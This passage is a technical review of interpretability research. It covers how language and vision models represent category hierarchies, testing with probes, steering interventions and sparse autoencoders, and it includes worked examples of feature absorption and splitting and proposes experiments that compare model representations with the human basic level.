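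| Model, tested on organisms | Correct parent read | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 12% |

The category was about as readable in Qwen3 14B as in Llama 3.1 8B, but interventions to change it succeeded less than a quarter as often. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations affecting Qwen3 14B's predictions may not be linear. Similarly, in Llama 3.1 8B, a map fitted on one domain often still recovered the hierarchy in another, but interventions based on it succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never.

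An intervention can fail even when the network uses the category, because the direction may be slightly wrong or other layers and neurons may carry the same information. Successful interventions need controls, since a large enough change to any activation can disrupt the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues' directions succeeded for 57% of organisms, compared with 18% and 28% for two simpler kinds of direction on the same items. Random directions of the same length would give a baseline for the effect of disruption alone.

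Their criterion compares only two answers, so a change that made "France" very unlikely and "Germany" slightly less unlikely would also meet it. Researchers should check that the new answer becomes the most probable one and that unrelated answers stay the same. They should also check that a direction does what its label implies. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes many sparse autoencoder features whose labels match neither the text that activates them nor the effect of steering with them.

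### Comparing internal and behavioural boundaries

Interventions show whether a direction affects the output, but not whether the internal category has the same boundary as the one in the model's answers. To compare them, researchers can give the model a set of items, record a probe's score for "bird" on each, and ask "Is this a bird?" about the same items. The set should include typical birds, atypical ones such as penguins, and similar outsiders such as bats. (In a text-only test, the sentence has to make clear that the bat is an animal.)

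Suppose the probe scores a robin at 2.0, a penguin at 0.5, a bat at −0.3 and a salmon at −1.5, so that its boundary at zero correctly separates birds from non-birds. If the model calls the robin a bird but not the salmon, there are four possible combinations of answers for the penguin and the bat.

| Is a penguin a bird? | Is a bat a bird? | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The answers follow the probe's boundary |
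| No | No | The answers use the same score with a stricter threshold |
| Yes | Yes | The answers use the same score with a more lenient threshold |
| No | Yes | The answers depend on something else, such as flight |

The middle two patterns are an underextension and an overextension in behaviour, but the internal ordering of the animals could still be correct. In the last pattern, the model accepts the lower-scoring item and rejects the higher-scoring one. No threshold can produce that result, so the information the probe recovers does not determine the model's answer.

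A probe can also reject an item that the model classifies correctly. In one of Sakata and colleagues' examples, the directions in Llama 3.1 8B correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans but then led to "fish" instead of "mammal". The model could presumably give the right answer, because the researchers had kept only relations that it answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. It may have learned "dolphins are mammals" as a separate fact while its representation of dolphins remained close to fish, or the directions may have been inaccurate. In a sparse autoencoder, absorption could cause a similar mismatch. Asking about a new property could help to distinguish these explanations. If a model calls penguins birds but does not apply a new fact about all birds to them, it may be recalling a sentence without using the category.

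Steering can then test the boundary item by item. If the model's answers depend on the probe's score, with a threshold of zero, raising the score by slightly more than 0.3 should make the model classify the bat as a bird, while the salmon should need more than 1.5. Lowering it by slightly more than 0.5 should make the model stop classifying the penguin as a bird, while the robin should need more than 2.0. If every item needs about the same change, or the items rank differently, the probe's score is a poor guide to the boundary the model uses, even if large changes always flip the answer.

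### A test at three levels

None of these studies compares the use of superordinate, basic and subordinate categories. Park and colleagues cover many levels of WordNet but do not ask which of them is basic. Sakata and colleagues group organisms by depth, which puts "bird" and "mammal" together. However, the students tested in 1976 treated "bird" as basic, while most people would call a particular mammal a dog or a horse.

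To compare levels of the animal and vehicle taxonomy directly, researchers could find one direction that separates animals from vehicles, one that separates dogs from birds, and one that separates Dalmatians from beagles, using the same number of examples for each. They would then steer the model along each direction and ask it to choose between the two categories at every level. Under Park and colleagues' theory, steering towards "animal" should leave the choice between dog and bird unchanged, and steering towards "dog" should leave the choice between breeds unchanged.

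Researchers could also remove each direction from the embeddings and see which judgements fail. To remove a direction w from an embedding h, they subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) × w

In the two-dimensional example, removing the animal direction moves dog words from (1, 1) to (0, 1) and bird words from (1, −1) to (0, −1). This preserves the difference between dogs and birds but removes the component they shared. If "dog" had a special role inside a network, removing its direction should impair judgements about what dogs eat or how they behave, as well as the choice between dog and bird. It should also impair those judgements about diet and behaviour more than removing the direction for "animal" or "Dalmatian" does. As a control, researchers would remove random directions that account for the same amount of variation in the embeddings, because removing a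 direction along which the embeddings vary more is likely to do more damage, whatever that direction represents.

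## Sparse autoencoder features as categories

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to represent another network's activations using a few active features from a large set, called its dictionary. Researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to, whereas to train a probe for "dog" they have to decide in advance to look for dogs. If a network had a basic level, features for "dog" and "chair" might therefore appear in the dictionary without researchers specifying those categories. But SAE training also favours some levels over others, so a feature's level, and any gaps in what it covers, may come from the SAE instead of the network.

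### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE turns an embedding x into a list of feature activations a, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list:

a = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt embedding x̂ is a constant plus the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give the usual training loss as

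loss = (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the activations)

The second term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, an SAE could rebuild each embedding from hundreds of weakly active features that nobody could interpret. Top-K SAEs keep the k largest activations for each input and set the others to zero, so they don't need this penalty.

Both rules discourage describing one thing at several levels. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for being a dog and one for whatever sets Dalmatians apart from other dogs. A beagle is then (1, 0) and a Dalmatian is (1, 1). The SAE has a dog feature, with direction (1, 0), and a Dalmatian feature. Every direction has length 1, and the table shows three possible directions for the Dalmatian feature. The SAE can rebuild both embeddings exactly with any of the three.

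| Direction of the Dalmatian feature | Dog activation on a Dalmatian | Dalmatian activation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the top row, the Dalmatian feature represents only what is specific to Dalmatians, so the dog feature has to fire too. In the bottom row, the Dalmatian feature also includes the dog information, and the dog feature does not fire. With λ = 0.1, the penalty on a Dalmatian is 0.2 in the top row and 0.14 in the bottom row, so training favours the bottom row, where the "dog" feature has become a feature for dogs other than Dalmatians.

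This is absorption, in which a broad parent feature fails to fire on cases where a narrower child feature fires instead. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, distinguish this "hard" form from a "soft" one, in which both features fire but the parent fires more weakly as the child fires more strongly. The middle row shows soft absorption.

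Training a Top-K SAE similarly favours absorption. Suppose k = 2 and the Dalmatian is also running, which adds a third number to its embedding. An SAE that represents "dog", "Dalmatian" and "running" separately needs three features, so it has to leave one out, which gives a squared error of 1. An SAE with an absorbing Dalmatian feature needs only two and makes no error.

### Feature splitting and the size of the dictionary

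Researchers choose how many features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has, and this choice can determine whether its features represent broad or narrow categories. In feature splitting, a larger SAE has several narrow features where a smaller SAE has one broad feature.

The taxonomy of eight kinds of animals and vehicles, with each kind again written as 26 ones and zeros, shows how this can happen. Suppose an SAE can use only one feature per input and has no constant terms. The table gives the best set of features for each of three dictionary sizes.

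| Features in the dictionary | What each feature covers | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Animals or vehicles | 2.75 |
| 4 | Dogs, birds, cars or boats | 0.50 |
| 8 | One kind, such as Dalmatians | 0 |

The embeddings are the same in every row. A researcher who trained only the four-feature SAE would find basic-level features, and one who trained only the eight-feature SAE would find breeds. The level of the features in a single SAE is therefore weak evidence about the network.

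The rate at which the error falls is better evidence, because it depends on the embeddings. The fall slows sharply after four features, as it did for clusters in the earlier compression example. Researchers could look for a similar slowdown by training SAEs of many sizes on one network. It would probably be less sharp, because real SAEs use many features at once and some kinds of thing appear far more often than others.

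*A is for Absorption* (2024) studied splitting in SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers used probes to identify a token's first letter from a fixed number of SAE features, and checked how much a second feature improved the score.

The score was F1, which combines the share of true cases a probe detects with the share of its detections that are correct. If two features each fire on a different half of all dogs, a probe that reads one of them has an F1 of 0.67, and adding the second raises it to 1. If a dog feature misses only the Dalmatians, and they are a tenth of all dogs, F1 starts at 0.95 and has little room to rise. A large jump therefore indicates splitting. In one SAE, the score jumped for the letter L but stayed about the same for N. Splitting and absorption were both more common in sparser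 SAEs, and absorption was also more common in wider ones (those with more features).

Researchers can also choose the level by setting the dictionary size. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes an SAE trained on photographs of living things from the iNaturalist collection. The researchers divided its features into nested groups of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536, matching the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection. To find a feature's level, they took the 16 photographs that activated it most, found the narrowest biological category shared by each pair, and measured how deep that category was in the taxonomy. Features in later groups tended to be narrower.

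Since the group sizes came from the taxonomy, this result doesn't show that the network itself has five levels. Biological ranks also don't match the levels people use. "Bird" corresponds to a class, "dog" to roughly one species, and "tree" to no rank.

### SAEs designed to keep broad features

Several designs try to keep parent features active when their child features fire. Matryoshka SAEs have to rebuild each embedding several times. In one version, the first 96 features must rebuild it alone, then the first 288, and so on up to the full dictionary of 6,144. If the dog feature is in the first group and the Dalmatian feature is in a later one, the first group's squared error on a Dalmatian is 1 when the dog feature fires fully and 2 when it is silent. Absorption would therefore add 1 to the error, which outweighs the 0.06 it saved in penalty in the earlier example. This protects a parent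 only when its child is in a later group, and the last group in this version contains more than half of all the features.

The other version nests the sparsity limit, so the SAE has to rebuild the embedding from its 64 largest activations, then from its 128 largest, and so on. A parent feature that isn't among the 64 largest can still contribute to the next reconstruction.

The hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) of Muchane and colleagues builds the hierarchy into the network. Each top-level feature has its own small SAE, which can activate only one child feature, and only when the parent is active. A child therefore can't switch off its parent without switching itself off too. Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B as it processed Wikipedia articles. The H-SAEs showed less absorption than Top-K SAEs on the first-letter task, and their absorption increased more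 slowly with dictionary size.

They also had fewer duplicate features for different languages. When the researchers translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest features on the last token, the English and French sets differed by an average of 8.4 features out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for a standard SAE. But not all of the learned hierarchies are taxonomies. One "marriage" feature has a child feature for divorce, which is not a kind of marriage.

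Tree SAEs (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026, *Tree SAE*) also let a child feature fire only when its parent does, but they can have more than two levels and can move inactive children to new parents during training. Each level, together with the levels above it, has to rebuild the embedding.

Cao and colleagues argue that two features can fire together without being parent and child. One of their features responded to expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", but was also weakly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. Under the usual rule, which is based on features firing together, the political feature would count as a kind of time expression. They therefore also require the directions of both features to resemble the direction of a probe trained to detect the child.

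On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs showed less splitting and absorption than Top-K SAEs and about as much as Matryoshka SAEs. They also had many more pairs that met both conditions, but this comparison favours them because their training loss rewards the second condition. Tree SAEs had more features that never fired.

*TaxoSAE* (2026) trains a stack of SAEs to match a taxonomy that the researchers supply. The trained model can assign a new concept to the broader category above it. The taxonomies have three levels, with at most 18 categories at the narrowest. Because the researchers choose the levels, such an SAE can't show which levels the network would have had without the supplied taxonomy.

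### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues compared several of these designs on the same data. They first listed the requirements a hierarchy of features should meet and chose a measure for each.

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| A feature has a clear meaning | How similar the pictures that activate it are |
| A child is more specific than its parent | How often the child's pictures are more alike than the parent's |
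| Children of one parent are related | How similar the children's pictures are to one another |
| An active child implies an active parent | How often the parent fires when the child does |
| The parent is at least as active as the child | How often this holds when both fire |
| An active parent usually has an active child | How often at least one child fires when the parent does |
| Parent and child grow stronger together | Rank correlation between the parent's activation and its most active child's |

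The last measure is the main test for soft absorption, but only a clearly negative value is evidence of it, because a low value can also occur without absorption. Suppose that some Dalmatians are more obviously Dalmatians than others, so that the second number in their embeddings ranges from 0.2 to 1. If the Dalmatian feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), its activation rises from 0.25 to 1.25 over this range while the dog feature's falls from 0.85 to 0.25, so there is soft absorption and the correlation is negative. If the direction is (0, 1), there is no absorption, but the dog feature stays at 1 throughout, so there is no positive correlation either.

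The relation between parent and child is also looser than in a taxonomy. Grandien and colleagues accept "tennis racket" as a child of "tennis", although a racket is not a kind of tennis.

### Mostly two levels

Grandien and colleagues trained six types of SAE on three encoders. CLIP learns to match pictures with text, DINOv2 learns from pictures alone, and Gemma-4 E2B is a Google model that takes both pictures and text. The SAE types were Top-K, the two kinds of Matryoshka SAE, H-SAE, EWG-SAE and MP-SAE. EWG-SAE gives separate groups of features different sparsity penalties. MP-SAE selects features one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left unexplained. Each SAE had about 6,100 features.

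Only H-SAE has an explicit hierarchy. For the others, the researchers linked two features as parent and child if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's total activity across 500,000 pictures. They then removed very small groups and features with very many children. The table shows the share of features in each hierarchy at the third level or below.

| SAE type | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma-4 |
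|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 4% | 12% | 3% |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary | 0.2% | 0% | 2% |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 34% | 16% | 20% |
| EWG-SAE | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| H-SAE | 0% | 0% | 0% |

H-SAE has two levels by design. MP-SAE produced no hierarchy on CLIP, probably because it avoids activating similar features together. Grandien and colleagues conclude that only the nested-sparsity version learns more than two levels. This conclusion fits the CLIP results well, but on DINOv2 an ordinary Top-K SAE came fairly close.

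Even the nested-sparsity hierarchy may be shallower than it looks. On CLIP, features became clearly more specific from the first level to the second but hardly changed after that. About 1,700 of the 3,341 features also overlapped with a sibling, with both firing on more than half of the pictures that activated either one. Some of the lower levels may therefore consist of near-duplicates.

An encoder may represent more levels of category than its SAE features show. If a dog feature doesn't activate on any Dalmatian, the 90% rule can't link it to a Dalmatian feature, however well the encoder represents Dalmatians as dogs. Hard absorption therefore removes links from the hierarchy before anyone measures it. The rule can also create false links, such as the one between time and politics, because it sets no minimum activation strength for the parent feature.

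Soft absorption remained in the links that passed the rule. In Top-K SAEs, parent features often activated more weakly than their children, and the strengths of the two were poorly correlated. The average correlation between parent and child was positive in every type of SAE, but it was negative in many groups. The Matryoshka designs made parents and children activate together more reliably but did not remove soft absorption.

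H-SAE did much worse on pictures than it had on text. Its parent and child features fired together by design, but the parents were usually more specific than the children, and many of the children had no clear meaning. The cause may be too few top-level features rather than the pictures. This H-SAE had only 361, whereas the H-SAEs that Muchane and colleagues illustrate have about 8,000 or 16,000, so each parent may have had to cover unrelated things. Neither study tested this explanation.

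Features can fire in the pattern expected of a hierarchy even when the hierarchy is not semantically meaningful. With a different rule for linking features, MP-SAE did produce a hierarchy on CLIP. When parent and child were both active, the parent was at least as strong 94% of the time, but the child was more specific in only 3% of pairs. Grandien and colleagues checked the specificity measure on ImageNet's own hierarchy, where it ordered 94% of pairs correctly.

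### Swimming pools and billiard tables

Some of the learned groups are close to human categories. One feature in the nested-sparsity SAE covers birds and has a child feature for chickens, which has its own child features for hens, roosters and eggs. The bird feature also covers angels, probably because they have wings and feathers. A person might group pictures similarly by appearance, but wouldn't call an angel a bird or an egg a kind of chicken.

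Another feature groups swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, which look quite different but are all linked to the English word "pool". Grandien and colleagues attribute this grouping to CLIP's training on text, which draws together pictures that share a word.

This group probably reflects the encoder, unlike a level that comes from the dictionary's size. An SAE trained on DINOv2, which never learned from text, would be a useful control. But the feature doesn't show that CLIP overextends "swimming pool" to billiard tables. CLIP could place the two closer together than a person would and still match each picture with the right caption. To find out, researchers would need to test whether CLIP scores the caption "a swimming pool" higher than "a billiard table" for pictures of billiard tables.

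### Features as sets

Zhang and colleagues describe these problems by treating both human concepts and SAE features as sets. The set for "dog" contains every input that shows a dog, and a feature's set contains every input on which it fires. If a feature fires on 90 of 100 dogs and on 5 wolves, its set misses 10 dogs and wrongly includes 5 wolves. These errors are the same as underextension and overextension, but in a feature instead of an answer.

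Under this definition, a feature has split when several narrow features have sets that overlap little and together cover about the same inputs as the original feature's set. A parent feature has lost cases to absorption when its set misses part of a narrower concept. In an ideal hierarchy, the dog feature's set would contain all of the Dalmatian feature's set.

Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens in 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using the opening letters of tokens. These categories are perfectly nested, since every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". For each category, they chose the feature with the smallest set that covered 70% of the category's members. Among 58,104 nested pairs of categories, only 0.8% had features with properly nested sets. In 39% of pairs, both categories had the same feature, and in 29%, neither feature's set contained the other's.

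The features often matched a slightly different category from the intended one. For example, the feature for tokens starting with "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". It seems to detect a "b" near the start of a token or of a word within it. Categories based on meaning showed a similar mismatch, as features for weekdays usually fell outside the set covered by the feature for time.

The Dalmatian example also makes absorption look too simple, at least for letters, because the features that take over a parent's cases need not be narrower versions of that parent. In one SAE, the "s" feature missed 682 tokens that began with "s". A feature for the fragment "st" covered 306 of them, but it also fired on "estanding", which doesn't begin with "s". Across the SAEs, nearly every absorbing feature fired on a set of tokens that only partly overlapped the parent's, and about half of the tokens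 it fired on did not begin with the letter in question.

The pattern also depended on sparsity. As Zhang and colleagues allowed more features to be active at once, the chance that a parent fired along with its child rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. The value of 0.41 reflects absorption, and 0.91 reflects a mostly nested pair. At 0.99, the features had become so broad that they covered unrelated things. The same network can therefore appear to have a hierarchy or not, depending on the SAE's sparsity setting.

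### Is absorption the network's own underextension?

A "bird" feature that does not activate on penguins resembles a child's refusal to call a penguin a bird, but an SAE can produce this gap even if the network's concept of birds is not narrow. In the two-number example, the first number is 1 for both beagles and Dalmatians, so a probe for "dog" would classify both as dogs. The dog feature does not activate on Dalmatians only because another feature already carries the information.

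Zhang and colleagues found direct evidence of this in Top-K SAEs. When a parent feature failed to activate, its score was usually still positive, but k other features scored higher. The encoder's scores therefore still contained evidence for the parent category, which the SAE's limit on active features then removed.

To find out whether the network also underextends the category, researchers have to ask it "Is this a dog?" about pictures of dogs that don't activate the dog feature and about equally clear pictures of equally typical dogs that do. If it answers yes equally often for both sets, only the SAE feature underextends the category. Where it answers yes less often for the first set, a probe trained on other breeds can help to explain why.

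| Dog feature | Probe for "dog" | Network's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Yes | Yes | The gap comes from the SAE |
| Silent | No | No | The network underextends "dog" |
| Silent | Yes | No | The network has the information but doesn't use it here |
| Silent | No | Yes | The network relies on something the probe misses |

The network's answer shows whether it underextends the word, while the probe only suggests why. DINOv2 can't answer questions, so researchers would have to train a classifier on its embeddings, which would test only what the embeddings contain.

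Removing features can mislead in the same way. Removing the dog feature changes a beagle from (1, 0) to (0, 0) but leaves a Dalmatian at (1, 1), so the network might stop classifying beagles as dogs but still classify Dalmatians as dogs. Removing the Dalmatian feature is a more informative test. If that feature carries only what is special about Dalmatians, the Dalmatian's embedding becomes (1, 0), and the network should still classify it as some kind of dog. If the feature has absorbed "dog", the embedding becomes (0, 0), and the network should no longer classify it as a dog.

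People are most likely to leave atypical members out of a category, such as penguins out of birds. Absorption should affect any kind of bird that has its own feature, including robins if they appear often enough in the SAE's training data. If a bird feature doesn't activate on either robins or penguins, absorption is a more likely explanation than a human-like category boundary.

None of these SAE studies reports this check on ordinary categories such as dogs or birds. The studies of first letters come closest, but their categories have no typical members or basic level.

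### Comparing SAE features with the human basic level

No one seems to have compared the levels of SAE features with the basic level that people use. The closest work is *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which uses categories such as "bird", members such as "hawk" and "penguin", and human ratings of how typical each member is. It measures how many active features two words share and tests whether this overlap matches human categories and typicality ratings better than ordinary embeddings do. Its data, like the datasets Shani and colleagues used, have only one level per category, so they can't show whether the middle level of a taxonomy stands out.

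Absorption could also distort this kind of comparison. If a feature specific to "penguin" has absorbed the bird information, "penguin" will share fewer features with "bird". That would look like a typicality effect even if the network treated penguins as ordinary birds.

To test for a basic level, researchers could train SAEs with many dictionary sizes and sparsity settings on one network. At each setting, they would find the single feature that best matches each of "animal", "dog" and "Dalmatian", and do the same for other taxonomies whose basic level is already known from how people name things. They would need many settings because almost any level could have the best match at a single dictionary size. If the network itself has a basic level, single features should match "dog" and "chair" well over a wider range of settings than they match the categories above and below. The SAE's training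 data would have to include similar numbers of examples of each breed, because a common breed is more likely to get a feature of its own.
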